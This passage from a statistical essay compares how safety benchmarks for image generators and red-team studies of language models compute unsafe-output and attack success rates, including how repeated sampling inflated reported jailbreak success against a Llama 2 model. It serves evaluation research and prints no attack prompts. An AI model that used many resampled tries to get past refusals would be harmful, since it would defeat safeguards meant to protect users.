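With one image per prompt, the unsafe fraction for each prompt is either 0 or 100%, so the maximum is 100% whenever at least one of the 25 images is unsafe. The original measure would therefore have been useless in Han and Lee's test, because 41% of images were unsafe without a defense and practically every draw of 25 would have given 100%.

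They replaced it with a different quantity under the same name. Their appendix defines the new quantity as the highest classifier score, on a scale from 0 to 1, among 25 randomly drawn images, averaged over many draws. The score reflects how strongly the classifiers respond to a single image. But the main text still describes the measure as the maximum proportion of inappropriate images a user can expect within a batch of 25 prompts. Someone who reads only the main text will take the 0.95 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to mean that 95% of the images in the worst batch were unsafe.

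The two versions can rank generators in opposite orders. Suppose two generators are tested with four images per prompt, and each has 25% of its images flagged. Generator A fails on all four images for a quarter of the prompts, with scores just above the threshold of 0.5, while generator B fails on one image for every prompt, with very high scores.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that give flagged images | A quarter of them | All of them |
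| Flagged images for each such prompt | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Score of a flagged image | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Score of any other image | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Per-image rate | 25% | 25% |
| Highest row fraction among 25 prompts (original version) | 99.9% | 25% |
| Highest score among 25 images (2026 version) | 0.60 | 0.98 |

A is four times as bad as B under the original version, but B is clearly worse under the 2026 version. B's images may still not be more harmful, because a high score can simply mean that the classifier is more certain.

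The change of definition is hard to see from the published values, which were 0.96 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 under the original definition and 0.95 for version 1.5 under the new one. Their similarity is weak evidence of a successful replication, because both measures have a ceiling of 1 and the maximum of 25 draws from a list of risky prompts will usually be close to it.

Both names have older counterparts in research on language models. RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) tests how often language models continue a text with something toxic. Its "expected maximum toxicity" is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. Its "toxicity probability" is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation among the 25, an any-of-25 rate. The "inappropriate probability" in the image papers is a per-image rate, despite the similar name.

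Han and Lee's maximum resembles the older one in that it uses scores. However, it compares images from different prompts, whereas Gehman and colleagues compared repeated outputs for one prompt. The maximum in *Safe Latent Diffusion* is of a third kind, since it compares whole prompts by their share of flagged images. (Schramowski and colleagues had first tried to use the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts as well, but Stable Diffusion often responded with pictures of random letters.)

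### Attack success rate and similar names

Red-teaming means trying to provoke unsafe output in order to find a system's weaknesses, and its usual summary is the attack success rate. Some red-teaming papers count a prompt as a success if any of a few images is unsafe, while others count every image separately. Few names are as explicit as the "prompt-level" and "line-level" rates of Xue and colleagues. Three recent benchmarks use four different names:

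| Benchmark | Name of the rate | Images per prompt | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | Risk ratio | 2 | Prompts with at least one unsafe image |
| *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | Prompt effectiveness | Not stated in the main paper | Unsafe images among all images |
| *From Seed to Harvest* | Average attack success rate | 1 from each of five generators | Unsafe images among all images |
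| *T2ISafety* | Safety rate | Not stated in the main paper | Safe results, without a formula |

*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, collects 6,432 prompts in 14 risk categories and reports two rates for different purposes. It uses prompt effectiveness to compare its prompts with other collections, and the rate was 74.1% for its own prompts and 32.0% for I2P. It uses the risk ratio to compare generators, and this averaged 79.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. The risk ratio is an any-of-2 rate, so the 92.3% is not comparable with the 74.1%.

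With only two images per prompt, we can still infer a fair amount about the per-image rate from an any-of-k rate. By the bounds derived earlier, a risk ratio of 79.0% corresponds to a per-image rate between 54% and 79%, and one of 92.3% to a per-image rate between 72% and 92%. These ranges overlap slightly, so ranking the two generators by per-image rate could in principle reverse their order.

The choice of prompts may have affected that comparison more than the any-of-2 rule did. Zhang and colleagues first tried all candidate prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and dropped those whose images lacked the intended risky content. They then tested eight generators on the remaining prompts, and Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest risk ratio. They plausibly attribute the high ratios of newer generators to following instructions better. But keeping prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 or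 FLUX also tends to raise the ratios of those two relative to generators that weren't used in the selection.

Their definition of an unsafe image is also unusual. They give a vision-language model a description of the risk in each prompt, and the model checks whether the image shows that risk. If a prompt about theft produces a nude, the image would count as safe unless the description mentioned nudity, whereas NudeNet would flag it.

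In *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), "average" means an average over generators. Language models expanded 1,000 human-written prompts into about 27,650 new ones. Five generators (DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion) each made one image per prompt, more than 138,000 in total. NudeNet flagged 31% of the images, Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 36%, and Q16 flagged 12%.

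These figures describe the prompts more than any particular generator. A rate of 31% could mean that each of the five generators produced unsafe images 31% of the time, or that one always failed and the other four failed about 14% of the time. Since each prompt has five images, one could calculate an any-of-5 rate, but it would be the share of prompts on which at least one of five different generators fails. In a test of one generator with five seeds, the same name means the share of prompts on which that generator fails at least once.

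*T2ISafety*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, reports a "safety rate", for which higher is better. The main paper leaves many details to a supplement and gives neither a formula nor the number of images per prompt. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safety rate on 1,787 prompts about toxic content such as violence and hate was 52.7%. If that is the share of images that were safe, 47.3% of the images were unsafe. But if, say, a prompt counted as safe only when all of four images were safe, the per-image unsafe rate could be anywhere from 15% to 47%.

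*T2ISafety* and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* also disagree about whether Safe Latent Diffusion or UCE is the better defence against sexual content. UCE is a concept-erasure method that edits the generator's weights directly.

| Defence | *T2ISafety*, 100% minus the safety rate | *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 18.1% | 87.4% |
| UCE | 22.9% | 61.8% |

The any-of-2 rule can't explain the disagreement. Safe Latent Diffusion's risk ratio of 87.4% implies a per-image rate of at least 64.5%, whereas UCE's per-image rate can't exceed its risk ratio of 61.8%. Apart from sampling noise, UCE would therefore still have looked safer in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* if Zhang and colleagues had counted single images. The cause must be something else, such as the prompts, the classifier, the settings of the defences or the generator, which was Stable Diffusion 1.5 in one benchmark and 1.4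 in the other.

The counting rule might affect how PixArt-α ranks. It has the second-lowest safety rate for toxic content among the 15 generators in *T2ISafety*, but the lowest average risk ratio among the eight in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*. Xue and colleagues found that a PixArt model concentrated its unsafe images on fewer prompts than other generators did, which makes a generator look safer when testers count unsafe prompts rather than unsafe images. However, the two benchmarks cover different kinds of content, and with only two images per prompt, counting prompts gives a limited advantage.

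### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if their estimands, the quantities they estimate, are comparable. They give a medical analogy in which 65% of patients survive for two years on a new drug and 40% survive for three years on the standard treatment. Nobody would conclude from this that the new drug is better. Adding patients would make both percentages more precise, but they would still measure survival over different periods.

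According to their analysis, an estimand for this kind of test specifies what counts as a success, which population of requests the test prompts represent, the conditions under which the attempts take place, and how to combine the results of several attempts at the same request. The two versions of expected maximum inappropriateness differ in the last of these. The disagreement over UCE and Safe Latent Diffusion must come from one or more of the other three.

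The first of Chouldechova and colleagues' two conditions, conceptual coherence, requires comparable estimands. The second, measurement validity, requires that a test measure what it claims to measure. A test can fail this second condition because its prompts aren't harmful, in which case a high success rate is weak evidence about safety. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts for language models and checked the ten about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

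Most of their examples concern the rule for combining attempts. They discuss a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared their own method of getting harmful answers from a Llama 2 chat model with an older method. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%. Huang and colleagues' method collected 392 answers to each prompt and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the older method got only one answer per prompt. With 392 tries, even a prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each try gives at least one 98% of the time. The older method might have done as well or better with the same number of tries, but we can't tell from the published rates.

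Huang and colleagues also concluded that some sampling settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with the 49-answer experiment described earlier. The single-answer rate stayed near 20% at most temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose. For most settings, then, the apparent increase in vulnerability came from combining more varied answers with a rule that requires only one of them to succeed.

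Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem with baselines. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods on several language models, allowing each method about 50 tries per prompt. As a baseline, they sent each unmodified prompt once, and 31% succeeded on the 7B version of Llama 2. When Chouldechova's team sent the same prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best attack in the original study had reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different automatic judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent advantage may have come from the extra tries.

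Readers often can't tell which rule a paper used to calculate its rate. Chouldechova and colleagues write that definitions of attack success rate are "frequently ambiguous" and that the accompanying code often leaves out the calculation. Even technical labels such as "Top-1" refer to different rules in different papers. Chouldechova and colleagues use "Top-1" to mean at least one success among several tries.

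These differences in definition are largely unimportant within a single paper, where every generator or defence goes through the same test. Han and Lee tested all the defences in their main comparison on the same prompts, with one image per prompt and the same classifiers. "Inappropriate probability" therefore means the same thing in every row of their table, and readers can compare the defences without knowing how other papers define the term.

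But a paper does not always use the same protocol throughout, as the 392 tries against one show. A less obvious case is the main results table of *From Seed to Harvest*, which compares the new prompts with the human-written ones they came from. NudeNet flagged 31% of the images for the new prompts and 41% for the originals. Quaye and colleagues classified every image the generators made for the new prompts, but for the originals they classified the images people had submitted to Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe pictures. Participants presumably submitted images because they looked unsafe, which would raise the rate for the originals even if those prompts were no more effective.

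Grading every defence with the same classifiers can also favour one of them. Han and Lee trained their defence to lower the scores given by NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation classifier, then used both classifiers to grade all the defences. They recognised the problem and repeated the evaluation with Q16, which they had not used in training. Their defence still ranked first. On the ordinary I2P prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, Q16 flagged 20% of its images, compared with 23% for SAFREE, the next best.

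Chouldechova and colleagues add that standardising the set-up isn't enough if the judge makes more mistakes on one system's outputs than on another's. A flawed comparison often can't be repaired afterwards unless the original researchers recorded the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to rerun the experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

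## What do classifier mistakes do to each rate?

False flags can distort the any-of-k rate much more than the per-image rate, because one mistaken flag among k images makes a safe prompt count as affected. Missed detections tend to distort the any-of-k rate less than the per-image rate, because a classifier that misses one unsafe image may still flag another from the same prompt.

Until now, p and m have been chances of a flag, whether or not the flag was correct. In this section, p is the chance that an image for a given prompt is actually unsafe, as judged by a careful person using the tester's definition, and m is the average of p over the prompts. The chance of a flag is now q.

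### The per-image rate

Let T be the true positive rate, the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags, and F the false positive rate, the share of safe images that it flags. A share m of all images is unsafe and contributes Tm to the reported rate. The safe images contribute F(1 − m). The expected per-image rate is therefore

$$E[R_{\text{image}}]=T\,m+F\,(1-m)=F+(T-F)\,m$$

If a classifier flags T = 90% of unsafe images and F = 9% of safe ones, a generator whose images are 5% unsafe gets a reported rate of 13%, and one whose images are 80% unsafe gets 74%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true unsafe rate m equals F/(1 − T + F), which is 47% here. The reported rate is too high for generators below that point and too low for those above it, and the reported difference between any two generators is 81% of the true difference.

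That assumes the same T and F for both generators. Equal accuracy on both is not enough for a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful output half of the time and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has T = 90% and F = 30% on the first system but T = 76% and F = 16% on the second.

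A tester who knows T and F can solve the equation for m:

$$m=\frac{R_{\text{image}}-F}{T-F}$$

*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits set for them, uses this correction because its judge flags too many outputs. Testers can estimate T and F by comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a small sample of outputs, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes. If F is 9% and T is 90%, Stable Diffusion 1.4's published rate of 39% on I2P corresponds to a true rate of 37%.

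### How false flags accumulate

For the any-of-k rate, the chance of a flag takes the place of p in the single-prompt formula:

$$q_i=T\,p_i+F\,(1-p_i),\qquad E[R_{\text{any}}]=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-q_i)^k$$

If a generator never makes an unsafe image, every p is zero and every q equals F. Its per-image rate is then F for any number of seeds, but its any-of-k rate keeps growing:

| False positive rate | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 |
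|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 3.2% | 3.2% | 15% | 28% | 56% |
| 9% | 9% | 38% | 61% | 91% |

These figures assume that every prompt has the same F, which is unlikely. Images for one prompt share a subject and style, so the classifier might wrongly flag almost every image of a butcher's window but no images of a lake. False flags raise the any-of-k rate less when they cluster on a few prompts, just as truly unsafe images do. The table therefore gives upper bounds for a given average F. With an average F of 9%, a generator that never produces unsafe images could have an any-of-10 rate anywhere from 9% to 61%.

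Even a modest F can make concentrated risk look widespread. Suppose a tenth of the prompts always give unsafe images and the rest never do, so both true rates are 10%. With T = 90% and an evenly spread F of 5%, the reported per-image rate is 13.5% and the reported any-of-10 rate is 46%, which raises the multiplier from 1 to 3.4.

A small change in F could also produce a reversal like SAeUron's on FLUX.1 Dev, where the any-of-10 rate rose by 3.3 points. If half of the prompts carry no real risk and the defence raises F on them from 1% to 2%, the any-of-10 rate rises by more than four points and the per-image rate by only half a point. Nobody has shown that this happened with SAeUron, but the published rates are consistent with it.

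False positives change the per-prompt rate less when most affected prompts have several genuinely unsafe images, because those prompts would count as affected anyway. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for this reason, false positives often changed results less for repeated sampling than for single answers.

### How often classifiers flag safe images

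Schramowski and colleagues estimated the false positive rate of their Q16 and NudeNet combination at roughly 9%, the share of images it flagged under their strongest defence setting. They assumed that most of these flagged images were harmless, but did not label them to check. If some were unsafe, F under that setting was below 9%, because the reported rate is at least F whenever T is at least F.

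Q16 may be prone to such mistakes because it was trained on images that people in the United States had scored on a scale from immoral to praiseworthy. It learned to flag images with low scores rather than to detect a list of forbidden content.

The false flags also made the team doubt its expected maximum over many prompts, because each additional prompt is another chance for a batch with many mistakes. But if the mistakes were spread evenly, with F = 9% and ten images per prompt, a perfectly safe generator would have an expected maximum of only about 30% over 25 prompts and 40% over 200. The published figure for 25 prompts under the strongest setting was 60%, so the flags must have clustered on certain prompts, either because the defence failed there or because Q16 repeatedly misjudged the same kind of picture.

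Newer results are also evidence against an evenly spread F of 9%. Using the same two classifiers, Xue and colleagues found an any-of-10 rate of 38% on I2P for FLUX.1 Dev with the SafeDIG defence. An evenly spread F above 4.7% would have produced a higher rate even if every image were safe.

The tester's rules can matter as much as the classifier. *SHIFT* (2026) counts an I2P image as inappropriate if Q16 flags it or NudeNet detects any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and the belly. A picture of someone walking barefoot on a beach could count. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) ignores NudeNet detections with a confidence below 0.8, because lower thresholds gave many false positives. A stricter threshold usually lowers T as well as F.

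*InGuard* reports how often its annotator, a vision-language model, flagged images for prompts outside each risk category. Across five generators, the rate was 0.12% to 0.53% for pornography, 0.42% to 3.20% for gore and at most 0.07% for a set of protected cartoon characters. The paper warns that these are not measured false positive rates, since an image may contain blood that the prompt didn't ask for, and the annotator's instructions count any visible blood as gore. If every flag were a mistake, the 3.20% per-image rate could produce an any-of-10 rate of up to 28% in a test with ten images per prompt.

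A manual audit of about 1,000 of *InGuard*'s labelled images found an accuracy above 98%. If half of the audited images were harmless and all the mistakes fell on them, F, the share of harmless images wrongly flagged, could still be almost 4%. With ten images per prompt, up to a third of harmless prompts would then be falsely flagged at least once. *InGuard* made only one image per prompt, so false flags don't accumulate this way in its own rates.

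### Missed detections

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared several classifiers with human labels. Three experts looked at each of 8,015 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and decided by majority vote whether it showed nudity, violence or horror. The results for horror varied enormously:

| Classifier | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
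|---|---|---|---|
| MHSC, trained on labelled unsafe images | 74% | 16% | about 3% |
| CLIP, choosing the closest of four descriptions | 75% | 48% | about 15% |
| VQA, a model answering "does this figure show horror?" | 89% | 95% | about 13% |

The paper doesn't give the false positive rates, but they can be estimated from its other scores. The estimates are approximate because those scores imply that 29% of the images showed horror, while the paper's own count is 21.5%. MHSC and CLIP have almost the same accuracy, but MHSC misses five out of six horror images and CLIP raises far more false alarms.

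With a true positive rate as low as MHSC's 16%, the reported per-image rate would be about a sixth of the true one, leaving false flags aside. The any-of-10 rate can hold up much better:

| Chance that an image is unsafe (p) | True chance of an unsafe image in ten | Chance of a correct flag in ten | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 57% | 57% |
| 10% | 65% | 15% | 23% |
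| 1% | 9.6% | 1.6% | 17% |

Repeated tries help most with prompts that often produce unsafe images, because the classifier gets several chances to flag one. For a prompt that rarely fails, there is usually only one unsafe image to flag, so the any-of-10 rate falls by almost as large a proportion as the per-image rate. It should never fall by a larger proportion if T is the same for every prompt, but it can fall by far more percentage points. At p = 10%, the any-of-10 rate falls by 50 points and the per-image rate by 8.

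Clustering weakens this advantage too. Chen and colleagues attribute disagreements between classifiers and people partly to abstract or artistic content and to image quality. Since the prompt often sets the style, a classifier that doesn't recognise horror in charcoal drawings may miss it in all ten images from a prompt.

### Reviewing the flagged images

The easiest way to correct for false flags is to have people check the prompts with only one flagged image, since a single mistake there makes the whole prompt count as unsafe. In Xue and colleagues' I2P test of FLUX.1 Dev, about 2,540 prompts had at least one flagged image, and roughly a fifth of those had exactly one, as estimated with the beta model. People would therefore need to review about 500 of the roughly 11,600 flagged images. If all 500 flags were false, the any-of-10 rate would fall from 54% to 43%, while the per-image rate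 would fall by only one percentage point.

This leaves prompts with several flags unchecked. If half of all flags are wrong and the mistakes are independent, a prompt with one flag has a 50% chance of being a false alarm, and a prompt with three has a 12.5% chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request for language models, because one is often weak evidence. But if the classifier tends to repeat a mistake on images from the same prompt, all three flags may be wrong for the same reason. A more thorough reviewer would check each affected prompt's flagged images until finding an unsafe one, which for FLUX.1 Dev means checking at least 2,540 images.

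Correcting the per-image rate requires checking a random sample of all flagged images to estimate what share were flagged correctly. That share can be very low when unsafe images are rare: with m = 1%, T = 90% and F = 3%, only 23% of flags are correct. *RISE* (2026) therefore has people review every flagged image when a rate is in single digits, although its annotators often disagreed about images of violence, self-harm and hate.

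How much human labellers disagree depends on the content and the instructions. The two people who labelled 400 images for Leng and colleagues agreed on most of them and settled the rest by discussion. OpenAI's moderation classifier matched the final labels on 89.2% of the images. A sample of that size is large enough to roughly correct the per-image rate but not the any-of-k rate. If 200 of the images are safe and the classifier wrongly flags 9% of them, the plausible range for F is about 5% to 13%. For Stable Diffusion 1.4's rate of 39%, the corrected value is then between 34% and 40%, assuming T = 90%. With ten images per prompt, the same range of F means that false flags alone could affect 40% to 75% of safe prompts if they are spread evenly.

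Checking flagged images never finds the unsafe images that the classifier missed. People have to check unflagged images too, and if only 1% of those are unsafe, a sample of 300 will contain about three. A reviewer looking at unflagged images would also notice at once if they had collapsed into unusable pictures, which *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* warns can by itself give a defence a low flag rate.

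### Requiring two flags

A tester can also count a prompt as affected only if at least two of its images have a flag. This needs no human labour and no new images, and it removes most isolated mistakes:

| Chance of a flag per image (q) | At least one flag in ten | At least two flags in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 3.2% | 28% | 4% |
| 9% | 61% | 23% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% |

The drawback is that the table applies equally to correct and mistaken flags. A prompt that produces an unsafe image 1% of the time will rarely get two flags in ten images, so the rule suits tests for prompts that fail often but is a poor choice for finding rare failures. It also does little about mistakes clustered on particular prompts. A harmless prompt that the classifier wrongly flags half the time will almost certainly get at least two flags in ten images.

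Similar rules exist for other purposes. *VBench++* (2024), a benchmark for video generators, counts a video as unsafe only if more than half of its frames are flagged. According to *InGuard*, the prompt collection Six-CD keeps a prompt only if at least four of five images are unsafe. An at-least-two-of-10 rate needs its own name because it isn't comparable with published any-of-10 rates.

### A baseline of harmless prompts

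Running the same test on harmless prompts, with the same generator, classifier and k, shows directly how many of them get at least one flag. Unlike a calculation from F, this baseline already includes the effect of clustering. If a share B of harmless prompts gets a flag, a rough correction is

$$\text{corrected any-of-}k\text{ rate}=\frac{R_{\text{any}}-B}{1-B}$$

With a baseline of 20%, the formula corrects an any-of-10 rate of 54% to 42.5%. It is exact in expectation if the classifier misses nothing and false flags are equally common on risky and harmless prompts. If the classifier misses unsafe images, the corrected rate will tend to be too low.

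Measuring the baseline mainly takes computing time, since 1,000 harmless prompts with ten images each add 10,000 images. Choosing the prompts is harder, because they should resemble the risky ones in subject and style. Landscapes and kittens would give a baseline near zero even if the classifier often mistakes red paint for blood. *InGuard* includes some harmless prompts written close to the boundary, such as one for a round blue robot animal without ears, which looks like the protected character Doraemon but isn't. Six-CD takes risky prompts and deletes the unwanted concept.

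Prompts this close to the boundary can also produce unsafe images. The oil-painting prompt from earlier asks for nothing indecent but still sometimes yields a nude. Treating these correct flags as mistakes would make the correction too large, so someone has to look at the flagged images from the baseline as well.

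## How many images per prompt does each rate need?

The per-image rate needs only one image per prompt, and an any-of-k rate needs at least k. A tester who can afford a fixed number of images therefore has to choose between covering more prompts and learning more about each one. (In this section, p is once again the chance of a flag, whether or not the flag is correct.)

One image per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of m but doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. A second image per prompt would be enough to distinguish the earlier concentrated and even generators. Every flagged prompt would produce another unsafe image with the concentrated generator, but only about a tenth would with the even one.

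The algebra shows what each extra image adds. With two images, the chance of at least one flag is

$$1-(1-p)^2=2p-p^2$$

so the any-of-2 rate depends on the average of p² as well as on m. The average of p² is the chance that two images for the same prompt both get a flag, and only a test with pairs of images can measure it. In the same way, the any-of-k formula contains powers of p up to the k-th, and estimating the average of the k-th power takes k images for the same prompt. Ten images per prompt are therefore enough for every any-of-k rate up to k = 10. Going beyond that takes an assumption about how p varies, such as the beta model.

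### Getting smaller k from a larger record

Suppose a tester has ten images per prompt and wants an any-of-4 rate, to compare with a paper that used four. Looking at only the first four images of each row would work, but it throws away 60% of the data. It is better to average over every way of choosing four images from the ten. The formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who needed it to test Codex, a language model that writes Python functions. For a prompt with c flagged images among n, the estimate is

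$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the bottom of the fraction counts the ways to choose k images from n, and the top counts the ways that avoid all the flagged ones.

With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 4, there are 210 ways to choose four images, and 70 of them use only the eight unflagged images. The estimate is 1 − 70/210 = 0.667. Averaging these estimates over all prompts gives the any-of-4 rate.

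This is right on average because any four of the ten images are independent samples for that prompt, so the chance that all four are clean is (1 − p)⁴. The fraction averages over all 210 such sets, and their overlap doesn't change its expected value.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues showed that the "plug-in" estimate, which puts the observed rate into the single-prompt formula as p, is too low on average. Here p is estimated as 2/10, which gives 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.590. This is equivalent to drawing four images with replacement. Because the same image can come up more than once, the draw is less likely to include a flagged image than a draw of four different images.

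This may look like the wrong conclusion, because if p is exactly 20%, then 0.590 is the correct answer. But the tester doesn't know p, and a prompt with p = 20% gives exactly two flags in only 30% of tests. The two methods have to be judged over all the results that such a prompt can produce:

| Flagged images among ten | Chance if p = 20% | Subset estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0 | 0 |
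| 1 | 27% | 0.400 | 0.344 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.667 | 0.590 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.833 | 0.760 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.929 | 0.870 |
| 5 or more | 3% | 0.976 to 1 | 0.938 to 1 |
| Average | | 0.590 | 0.531 |

The plug-in estimate is six points too low. The shortfall again comes from the concavity of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which means that a result with too few flags lowers the estimate by more than a result with too many raises it. Generating more images per prompt shrinks this bias, so a tester who uses the plug-in estimate can make a generator look more dangerous just by generating more images. In the Codex tests, the gap had not fully closed even with more than 5 × k samples.

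The subset formula includes both of the usual rates as special cases. It gives c/n when k = 1, and when k = n it gives 1 for any prompt with a flag. For the five-prompt table from the beginning, with 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0 flags, the rates for k from 1 to 4 are 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The formula also works for rows of different lengths if every row has at least k images and the tester fixed the lengths beforehand.

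With long rows the binomial coefficients become enormous. Chen, Tworek and colleagues generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems and used k up to 100, so they multiplied simple factors instead. The fraction in the formula equals

$$\prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

which in the example is (1 − 4/9)(1 − 4/10) = 1/3.

Calculating an any-of-k rate requires only the number of flagged images for each prompt. Leng and colleagues made ten images per prompt with each of seven generators, 82,880 in total, and scored each prompt by the share of its images that were flagged. Those scores would be enough to calculate each generator's any-of-k rate for every k up to ten.

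A count of affected prompts is much less useful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses an example from the model card of the language model Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which an answer was more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur reads these as four affected prompts, or 1.2%, and says the share of harmful answers cannot be recovered. On that reading, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

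### Splitting a fixed number of images

A tester with a budget of 10,000 images could make one image for each of 10,000 prompts or ten for each of 1,000. If the prompts are a random sample from some larger population, the variance of the per-image rate has two parts, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* derives for language models:

$$\text{variance}=\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{N}+\frac{\text{average of }p(1-p)}{Nk}$$

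The first part comes from the choice of prompts and the second from the choice of seeds. If the total number of images Nk is fixed, the second part is the same however the images are divided among prompts. The first part shrinks as N grows, so for the per-image rate, adding prompts is always at least as good as adding seeds.

The size of the advantage depends on how unevenly the risk is spread. With the beta model fitted earlier to FLUX.1 Dev on I2P, the two averages in the formula are almost equal, at 0.094 and 0.093. The resulting standard errors, in percentage points, are:

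| How 10,000 images are split | Per-image rate (25%) | Any-of-4 rate (43%) | Any-of-10 rate (54%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts × 1 | 0.4 | not measurable | not measurable |
| 2,500 prompts × 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | not measurable |
| 1,000 prompts × 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

For the per-image rate, 10,000 images from 1,000 prompts are only as informative as about 1,800 images from separate prompts. But this is the only split in the table that can measure the any-of-10 rate, and it also gives the any-of-k rate for every smaller k. The middle column shows that more prompts are better for any-of-k rates too, once each prompt has k images. Four images per prompt measure the any-of-4 rate more precisely than ten do, even though the subset formula uses all ten images.

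The standard error of the even generator's per-image rate would be 0.3 points under any of these splits. For the concentrated generator, it would rise from 0.3 points with 10,000 prompts to 0.9 with 1,000, because the other nine images for each prompt would get the same verdict as the first.

Measurements on language models also support using more test items. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs of the same coding task, depending on the model. At 0.59, unlimited repetition could remove at most 41% of the variance in the average score, and at 0.95 only 5%. The FLUX.1 Dev fit implies a correlation of 0.50. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to differences between questions, and its planning method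 allocates budget to more questions first.

Prompts don't all need the same number of images. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) developed a way to divide a budget between new tasks and repeats of selected ones. With 1,100 outputs per model on a coding benchmark, it gave narrower confidence intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. An image tester who used such a scheme couldn't simply pool the images, because prompts with more images would get more weight.

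When there are no more prompts to add, extra seeds still help, but with quickly diminishing returns. I2P has 4,703 prompts, and writing good new ones is harder than changing a seed. For 1,000 prompts and the FLUX.1 Dev fit, the standard error of the per-image rate is 1.4 points with one image per prompt, 1.1 with three and 1.0 with ten. It cannot fall below 0.97, however many images are generated per prompt.

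That floor applies when the tester generalizes from the listed prompts to similar ones. If the tester only wants the rate for the listed prompts themselves, the first part of the variance disappears. For FLUX.1 Dev on all of I2P, the seeds alone give an error of 0.4 points with one image per prompt and 0.14 with ten.

Treating all the images as independent gives the wrong margin of error. *No Safe Dose* reports 15.58% ± 1.11 points for its run with 256 prompts and 16 seeds each, the margin the standard formula gives for 4,096 independent images. Based on the beta fit for that run, the margin should be about ±3.2 points for new prompts of the same kind and about ±0.8 points for the same 256 prompts with new seeds.

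### Why a steady average can hide unsteady prompts

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a single answer misrepresents a language model's usual behaviour. Four models answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times each, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, the label varied between answers to the same prompt for 18% to 28% of the prompts.

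For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared smaller samples with the majority label of all 20 answers. A single answer differed from the majority for about 7.5% of the prompts. Three answers reduced this to 4.9% and ten to 2.2%. Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. With five seeds at a single temperature, the share of prompts for which one answer disagreed with the majority rose from 1.3% at temperature 0 to 9.7% at temperature 1.

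These numbers don't carry over directly to unsafe image rates. The majority label is lenient, since a prompt that gets six harmful answers and 14 refusals still counts as refused. It is also easy to match when the model refuses 83% of the time. Some of the changes came from the judge. For another model, Qwen 2.5, the judge used in the comparison between models gave mixed labels to 9 of 154 prompts whose five answers were identical. NudeNet and Q16 shouldn't have this problem, because they apply a fixed calculation to each image.

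*No Safe Dose* tests how steady the average is for image generators. The team trained five models on its unfiltered data and five on data without flagged images, changing only the training seed within each group. Each model made 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds. In both halves of the published table, the row and the column for seed 42 contain the same numbers. This may be a copying error, so the figures here leave them out.

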